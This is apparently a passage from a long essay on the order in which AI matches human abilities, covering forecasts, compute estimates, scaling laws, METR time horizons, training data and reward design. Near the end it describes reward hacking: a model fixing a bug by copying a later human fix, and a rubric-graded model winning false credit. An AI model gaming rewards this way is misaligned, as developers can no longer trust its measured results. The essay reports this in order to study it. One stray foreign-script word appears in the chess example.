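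One event cannot show that 20% was the wrong probability, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But in most of its other misses, the panel also underestimated AI progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each.

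In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The panel made these mistakes about speed, but it has done better on order. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the expected year was 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The panel therefore expected AI to help solve a Millennium problem well before it could do office work in general,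 and so far events have followed that order. The experts had the advantage of answering in 2025 and 2026, when AI was already very good at competition mathematics. Their question about the Millennium problem was also easier, because AI only had to help solve it.

The exact question matters for other forecasts too. In June 2026, 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. But *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so some of the expected delay may have been time for human referees to check the proof.

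People who specialise in forecasting have not clearly done better than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a tournament that began in 2022, both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more. Forecasts over a single year are more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found one large miss, on a cybersecurity test where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some of the forecasters who explained their answers had relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

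### How well experts rank tasks

The six tasks ranked hardest in the 2023 survey provide fewer than six independent tests of its forecasts. Two are in mathematics and two are in machine-learning research, so one advance in training could help AI match humans sooner on both tasks in a pair. If AI had turned out to be bad at mathematics, the ranking would look quite good. But the 2016 survey and Frey and Osborne's scores erred in the same direction, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

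In all three cases, the experts seem to have ranked tasks largely by how hard people find them. Nearly everyone finds it easier to fold a shirt than to prove a new theorem. This method works reasonably well within one field. The 2023 respondents sensibly expected AI to replicate a study before it could do an original one, and to prove ordinary publishable theorems before a Millennium problem. AI did settle Erdős's conjecture four months before Navier–Stokes. But ranking the last abilities mostly means comparing different fields, and there the method fails, because a machine may have had far more practice in mathematics than in wiring, and a computer can check mathematical answers.

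Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. More thought might not have helped, since Tao and the superforecasters were badly wrong too. Averaging thousands of answers removes errors that differ from person to person, but if nearly everyone assumes that great mathematics requires most of what a human mind can do, the average will reflect that assumption.

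Many people now expect physical work to be the last thing AI matches humans at. They have seen AI prove the Riemann hypothesis while robots struggle with laundry, so they know more than the researchers of 2016 did. But anyone who puts an ability last only because AI is bad at it today could make a similar mistake, since AI was bad at proving theorems in 2016. A better argument would identify what AI needs to acquire the ability and explain why that will be slow to arrive.

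## How computing power affects progress

The simplest explanation for why AI might match an ability late is that it takes a lot of computing power. If abilities differ in how much they need, AI should match the most demanding one last, and the falling price of computers should indicate roughly when.

### Estimates from the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how fast a computer must be to do everything a brain does. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million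 instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the nearly even match between them seemed to support the estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

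Moravec expected computers with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was about right. A graphics card at roughly that price can now do around 10^14 simple operations a second, although these aren't quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. His predicted date didn't depend much on how accurately he estimated the brain's power. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, 10^16 operations a second, was 100 times higher than Moravec's, but in Moravec's data, computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold in ten years. At that rate, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

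Moravec also used hardware to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he points out that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. They moved to cheaper machines about as fast as computers improved, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, which he compares to an insect's brainpower. By 1997 personal computers had passed 100 MIPS, and programs were reading text and recognising speech.

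Abilities did seem to arrive in order of how much computing power they needed. Moravec estimated that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. But these figures are for the programs of the time, and a better program might need far less power or do something no earlier program could do at any speed.

### Erdil's four conditions

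Ege Erdil starts from a similar comparison but doesn't stop at hardware. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that four things should be enough to build a neural network that can do any cognitive task a human brain can do:

1. Computing power of 10^15 FLOP per second while the system runs, which is roughly what the brain is thought to use.
2. Training compute of 10^24 FLOP, because a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, and 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24.
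3. A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolution-like search could find with much less than 10^45 FLOP.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over the same lifetime.

The training algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into ability. Erdil takes the limit on its size from the human genome, which has to contain whatever learning procedure people are born with. The limit on the search for it comes from physics, which restricts how much useful computation could have happened during all of evolution.

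Erdil wrote in March 2025 that developers could already meet the first, second and fourth conditions for most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10^24 FLOP about two years earlier. Since AI still wasn't superhuman at every task, he concluded that developers must not have met the third condition, an algorithm as good as the brain's.

He then estimated how soon developers might find one. He assumed that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP so far, and that the total needed for the search was equally likely to fall in any tenfold step from there to 10^45. He expected the total used to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of the 15 to 19 steps and give a 16–20% chance of success. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argued that the true chance was significantly higher,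 because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power than a brain does, and can spread the cost of training over many copies.

The conclusion that the algorithm is missing holds only if the other three conditions are met, and the one about data is doubtful for some abilities. The 10% figure is even less reliable. It comes from spreading the probability evenly over the steps, and the only reason for doing that is that nobody knows where the answer lies.

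Erdil's reasoning about the order in which AI will match human abilities has held up better. He argued that if AI's algorithms are worse than the brain's, AI should do best at tasks where it has more data than people and the brain's own algorithms aren't especially good. He counted scientific reasoning among these tasks, although an influential study had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 supports his view. But his estimates of the brain's computing power didn't contribute to this prediction, because they are the same for every task.

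### Scaling laws

Brain comparisons give an amount of computing power that should be enough, but they don't tell a developer how much a model will improve with twice as much. Researchers answered that question with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in 2022. Hoffmann's group used this formula:

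L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants A and α determine how the error falls as the model grows, and B and β determine how it falls as the data grows. Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

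Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer can spend more computing power on a larger model, more data or both. The formula gives these results for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Error due to size | Error due to data | Total error, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
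| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

To get from the second row to the third, we divide the error due to size by 10^0.34, or about 2.19, and the error due to data by 10^0.28, or about 1.91. A hundred times the training compute therefore halves the avoidable error, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Chinchilla's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely options. The number falls to 6.1 for the imaginary model, and would still be 5.4 for a perfect one.

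Kaplan's group had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann's group recommended increasing model size and training data equally, and its model Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Erdil, later found problems with how Hoffmann's group had fitted its equation to the data. They published different constants but kept the form of the equation.

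The formula made progress predictable enough for companies to risk huge sums on training. But L is an average over every kind of text, so a fall of 0.12 could come from improvement on algebra, recipes or both. Even steady improvement can look sudden on a particular task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get them all right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the task jumps from 11% to 60%.

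These laws cover only the computing power used to train models to predict text. Since 2024, companies have also used large amounts of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They also use far more computing power while a model is answering. A model can reason at length before it replies, or thousands of copies can work on one problem, as they did on Navier–Stokes. The formula has no term for these uses, even though they can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting text.

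The computing power used for a new method can grow unusually quickly at first. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without many more chips, but it can't do the same once the share reaches 50%. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent fast pace of progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

### How long a task AI can finish

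We need a common scale to find out whether abilities rise together. METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and related work. The shortest took people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script, and the longest took many hours. The study used more than 800 timed attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average. Each model tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

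For each model, the researchers fitted a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. β is typically about 0.6 per doubling of task length. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

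The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period. *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. METR can no longer track the best models closely, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take 3.4 more doublings, or about two years at the old pace and one year at the new.

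An AI with a time horizon of two hours can still fail at some tasks that people finish in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

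An AI's measured time horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. AI's results were in line with the contractors' times, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon is better compared with a capable newcomer than with someone who knows the project.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine other benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These horizons were growing at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. One likely cause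 was clicking in slightly the wrong place, which accounted for 75% of the failures on one of these tests.

Tesla's self-driving software had a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with three months for a mathematics contest. If those rates continued, mathematics would gain more than a factor of ten on driving every year. The comparison is rough, because METR had to use a different method for driving, and a car's software must run on a small computer in the car. Still, it shows how one ability could fall further behind others even while all of them improve exponentially.

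### Waves and tides

METR's curves show success rates falling steeply as tasks get longer, so a fairly small improvement can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding at tasks of a given length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a crashing wave, which would hit some workers suddenly. If success depends only weakly on length, progress is more like a rising tide, with results on all tasks improving gradually.

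The researchers, working with the economist Neil Thompson at MIT, published first results on more than 3,000 tasks in April 2026 and extended the study to 6,648 in July. They took the tasks from the US government's database of occupations and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote realistic examples of these tasks and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

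Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The success rate fell only from about 60% to 53% when a task took people ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a slope four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to 34%.

Results were also fairly even across occupations, ranging from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out purely physical tasks, so the repair score measures how well the models wrote a mechanic's paperwork or advice, not whether they could fix anything.

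The study also found that models with more than 100 billion parameters did better than smaller ones, but mostly on short tasks. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Size is the study's closest measure of computing power, so this suggests that making models bigger doesn't by itself improve performance equally at every task length. The newer models, whose gains were more even, combine more computing power with better training methods and data.

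Mertens and colleagues project that the best models will produce acceptable answers for 88–97% of these tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue. This is plausible, since the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They warn that growth in computing power may slow, in which case the projection would be too high.

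The finding that long tasks are almost as easy for AI as short ones is open to doubt. Mertens and colleagues asked for answers of no more than 700 words and put all the necessary information in the request. Workers reported that tasks in computing and mathematics took 20 hours on average, and a page or two of text seems unlikely to replace all of that work. Mertens and colleagues reply that most answers were well below the limit, but the models may have written short answers because the instructions asked for them. METR's tasks do require long chains of correct steps, but they are mostly technical and have results that software can check.

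Both studies could be right about the work they cover. AI may be improving gradually at writing and advice in nearly every occupation while moving quickly from failure to success on longer programming projects. Neither study shows that AI is improving at all human abilities together, because Mertens and colleagues chose tasks suited to language models, which excluded most of the abilities AI is likely to match last.

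### The current pace

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

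Companies disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from computing power. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and greater investment. But in an interview published the following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

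METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to the report, as quoted by Zvi, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

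METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Growth at the usual rate would still have kept progress going at its usual pace, but something else must account for the speedup.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. She treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

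Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12, for how many times as productive they were with the company's best internal model.

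The calculation assumes that computing power for experiments ("research compute") didn't grow faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because a company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With research compute unchanged, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take about 7.4 times the labour. If research compute doubled, it would take about 4.2 times the labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

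Outsiders can't settle this because parts of METR's report are redacted. Tadepalli's objection is a good one, so computing power may explain more of the recent acceleration than METR's statement about training compute suggests. But the two causes are hard to separate, because AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas.

### Why more computing power doesn't settle the order

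The order in which AI matches human abilities must depend on something besides the total computing power available. AI could do research mathematics before it could do laundry. If computing power alone decided the order, cheap hardware with the power of a brain should have brought household chores within reach before 2026, since Moravec's and Erdil's figures are for the whole brain and any single ability should need no more than that. Large models need far more hardware than a $1,000 graphics card, but developers can afford that much for robots too.

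The effect of computing power on progress depends partly on how companies choose to use it. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record index score of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Within limits, a company can get AI to match a human ability sooner by devoting more computing power to it. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on Navier–Stokes would be much less useful for learning to wire a house, because there is less data to learn from and no quick way to check the result.

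## How data and feedback affect the order

Current models learn skills from records of what people have done and from their own trial and error, with rewards for good attempts. These sources cover some abilities much better than others, which could explain why AI proved famous theorems before it could fold laundry at human speed.

### Examples and rewards

Text is convenient for training a model to predict the next token because the right answer is already in the text. One passage provides many of these exercises, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out, and an article of 1,000 tokens provides 999. But this training steers the model towards what the text's human writers would have written, including their mistakes, so performance tends to level off around the human level.

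Reinforcement learning needs a grader to score the model's attempts, but no record of how anyone did the task. Training strengthens the attempts that score better. In a simple version, each attempt's score is compared with the model's average on that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from them.

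Developers therefore want tasks that the model already solves occasionally. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business of building and using training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, there is a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At 0.01%, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted.

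Examples usually have to come first because they bring the model to a level where it sometimes succeeds. Rewards can then take it further, even past human level if the grader can still tell better attempts from worse ones. Games such as Go are an exception. When a program plays against itself, one side always wins, so even a complete beginner gets a useful signal. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way and became far better at Go than any person.

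### Why mathematics and programming came first

Mathematics and programming have plenty of data and feedback. Textbooks, papers and public code contain a huge number of worked examples, and proof checkers and software tests can grade new attempts without a person. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner regards automatic grading as the main reason developers trained their reasoning models so heavily on these subjects. If people have to grade every attempt, the number of attempts is limited by how many the company can pay them to read, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power.

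The time an attempt takes can vary enormously between tasks. For example, a computer might check a proof in one second, a robot might fold an item of laundry in two minutes, and a company might need a year to judge a business decision.

| Task | Attempts per machine | Time for a million attempts with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 86,400 a day | 17 minutes |
| Fold laundry | 720 a day | 33 hours |
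| Make a business decision | 1 a year | 1,000 years |

These figures overstate how quickly a model can practice mathematics, since it takes longer to write a proof than a computer takes to check it. They also overstate how quickly a robot can practice, because somebody has to crumple the laundry again after each attempt, and robots break. For the business decision, "machine" means a whole company.

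Developers can make up for slow attempts by buying more machines. Matching one proof checker would take 120 folding robots, which is expensive but possible. More machines help less when results take a long time to arrive. A thousand companies could test a thousand decisions at once, but they would all have to wait a year for the results, so a learner would get only ten rounds of improvement in ten years. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a company may do well after a bad decision if its main competitor goes bankrupt.

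Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. For example, a reaction either produces a certain chemical or doesn't, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must follow strict rules has no single right answer, but a program can easily check whether it follows them. Training by reward therefore suits writing such poems much better than predicting reactions.

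Frey and Osborne came close to this idea in their 2013 ranking of jobs. Erdil quotes their view that computers do relatively well when "the criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". They reasoned that a programmer would have to write a rule for every situation. Programmers no longer have to, but clear criteria still matter because they make it easier to train AI by reward. By this standard, mathematics should have been among the easiest subjects to automate, although Frey and Osborne's model suggested the opposite.

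### What the records leave out

Training data mostly records results. A published proof omits the dead ends, and an email doesn't show what its writer decided not to say. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that this is why AI is jagged. Their term refers to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from what they do. They name six:

- metacognition
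- cognitive flexibility, such as dropping a strategy that has stopped working
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, which means leaping from observations to a possibly new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

In one example, researchers asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to write a chess app with three puzzles in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but they often set up illegal positions. The程序 already used a chess library that could have caught these errors. When the researchers repeatedly gave feedback to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept using the same failing approach.

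Mineault and colleagues also used METR's data to compare how quickly people's and models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a person and a model both succeed at half of 90-minute tasks. On the fitted curves, the person would succeed at about 20% of 16-hour tasks and the model at about 3%. The researchers think people do better because they notice their mistakes and recover. But the human curve combines the results of many people. If some are much more skilled than others, the best will keep succeeding at long tasks, and the combined curve will fall slowly even if nobody is especially good at recovering from mistakes.

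The rest of their evidence concerns what researchers measure. They took the 37 benchmarks that companies reported when launching three models and sorted them into three tiers of ability. Nearly all belonged to the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. Only two tested anything in the third tier, which includes flexibility, social reasoning and lifelong learning. The large brain-scan datasets they surveyed mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. This argument is partly circular, because the third tier comes from an earlier classification and consists of abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored, so we would expect few benchmarks to cover them.

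Mineault and colleagues propose training AI on three kinds of data about how people think. Researchers could build mathematical models of people's decisions to estimate the hidden steps behind them, track people's eyes or ask them to think aloud while they work, and record brain activity and behaviour together. Mineault's team suggests first collecting about 500 hours of data, perhaps from people playing games such as chess or Diplomacy, to see whether it improves AI before anyone pays for much more.

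AI became excellent at mathematics even though papers record little of how mathematicians think, so missing records can't be the whole explanation. Automatic checking let models find their own methods. Gaps in the records probably matter most where no good reward can make up for them. Cognitive flexibility may already be improving without the proposed data, since GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary AI research may fix the problem before neuroscience can help.

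### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of human text. It puts the useful stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues start with about 250 billion web pages, each with roughly 7,000 bytes of text. At four bytes per token, that is more than 400 trillion tokens, which they raise to 510 trillion after allowing for uncertainty in each number. They think only 10–40% of this is good enough for training, but a model can usefully train on the same text several times. If a fifth is usable and each token counts three times, the stock is about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024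 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach 300 trillion in about four years.

Such estimates can change quickly. In 2022 the group estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. Construction Physics reported in October 2026 that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, far less than the estimated stock of text.

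The supply of training text is still growing far more slowly than the demand. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training quadruples each year. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that new text is more useful after that. Eventually, according to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), only new data can reduce a model's error any further.

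The total also includes far more data for some abilities than for others. The web has a great deal of text about programming and very little that shows a robot how hard to grip a sock. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has 3,500 hours of demonstrations. A person is awake for about that long in seven months.

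### Synthetic data and simulated workplaces

Developers can also train models on text that other models have written, known as synthetic data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought this had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives two reasons for doubting that it helps elsewhere: nobody can verify the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and synthetic text is less varied than human writing. In mathematics, a company can generate a million solutions and keep only those that pass a check. Synthetic data has therefore helped most with abilities that already had good data and feedback.

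By 2026 companies were spending heavily on simulated environments where models can practise other work. An environment might include a copy of a holiday-rental website, tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, and a program that checks the answers. According to SemiAnalysis, a website copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack, and $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

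AI can now build some training environments, and *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) mentions a system that does so for about $4 each. Good environments are harder to build. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to use for training.

Some of the new environments simulate whole companies. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes Cirrus Sleep, an invented pillow manufacturer with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. In another environment, AI agents practise on a fictional wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents.

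A simulated company could cut the year's wait in the table to minutes. But the simulation would have to accurately reproduce how customers and competitors react, or a model would learn to succeed in a market that doesn't exist. Filing an expense report is much easier to simulate, because the software determines what happens next. Simulated environments should therefore speed up AI progress in routine office work more than in business strategy.

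Because of this kind of practice, the supply of text matters less than it seemed to in 2024. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all the improvement between models of the same generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to training after the text-prediction stage.

### Is a reward enough?

Wei claims in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is more careful than some researchers' view that AI can learn any task once somebody builds a reward for it. A task is easiest to verify when everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution, and when a check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, closely reflects their quality and can rank them. Wei thinks people can often make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests beforehand.

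Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But researchers prefer to build benchmarks they can score, so we learn little from these benchmarks about tasks that are hard to score, such as testing a new diet, which Wei says would take years.

His law is also difficult to disprove. When AI fails at a task, a supporter can always reply that the reward wasn't good enough. A better test is a task that is easy to check but that AI still gets wrong, such as the question about walking or driving to the repair shop. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy explained AI's uneven progress by whether a model can practise a task, which requires a way to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score. By 2026 he had added other factors. Notes by dsebastien give his formula as capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage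 × economic value. Because the factors multiply, a task that scores near zero on any of them will lag. The notes apply the formula to a similar mistake about how to get to a car wash, a question nobody had much reason to train models on.

The order therefore depends partly on what companies choose to teach AI. If AI lags on a checkable task only because nobody has paid to train it on that task, it could catch up quickly once somebody does. This is less likely when AI lags because the task's results take years to appear.

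Even when a company builds a reward, the model may find a way to earn it without learning the skill. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the software in which a person has already fixed it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a training task. Stopping it takes many rounds of revision, although models have become less prone to it.

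### AI graders

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another model to grade it. This has some promise because judging work can be much easier than doing it. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

The grader usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some of the marks. To teach a model to make good slides, a company might hire consultants and designers to write the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how well rubrics work for medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model with either a weak or a strong AI grader, then had three leading models check the grader's decisions.

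With the weak grader, the model's score rose sharply, but much of the gain was false. Early in training on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria the model had newly won credit for, and by the end they rejected 65%. The weak grader typically erred by giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With the strong grader, the share rejected by all three checkers stayed between 15% and 21%.

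Better grading didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be bad, and about 90% of the marks were for including something and only 9% for avoiding faults. When the three leading models judged with the rubrics, they rated the answers of the model trained with the strong grader higher than the original model's on 86% of medical questions, but without the rubrics they rated the original model's answers higher on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

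Researchers are working on better rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reduces reward hacking with a one-line change that makes the rubric reward vary during training. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward from examples of expert writing, because no program can check whether an essay is good. Both methods depend on human judgement of what a good answer looks like, and that judgement is a poor guide when the quality of advice becomes clear only years later.

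### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other kinds of task. This suggests that training on mathematics won't make up for the difficulty of grading other tasks.

The training method made a large difference. Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Imitating a stronger model's solutions raised the average mathematics score from 28 to 50, but lowered the average from 46 to 21 on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. Training by reward raised the mathematics average to 54 and the average on the other tasks to 53. The model trained by reward stayed closer to its original behaviour, which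 may be why it lost less of its other abilities.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the problems and the reward separately. They trained a small model on 5,000 prompts at a time, using either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score whole answers. These are some of the results:

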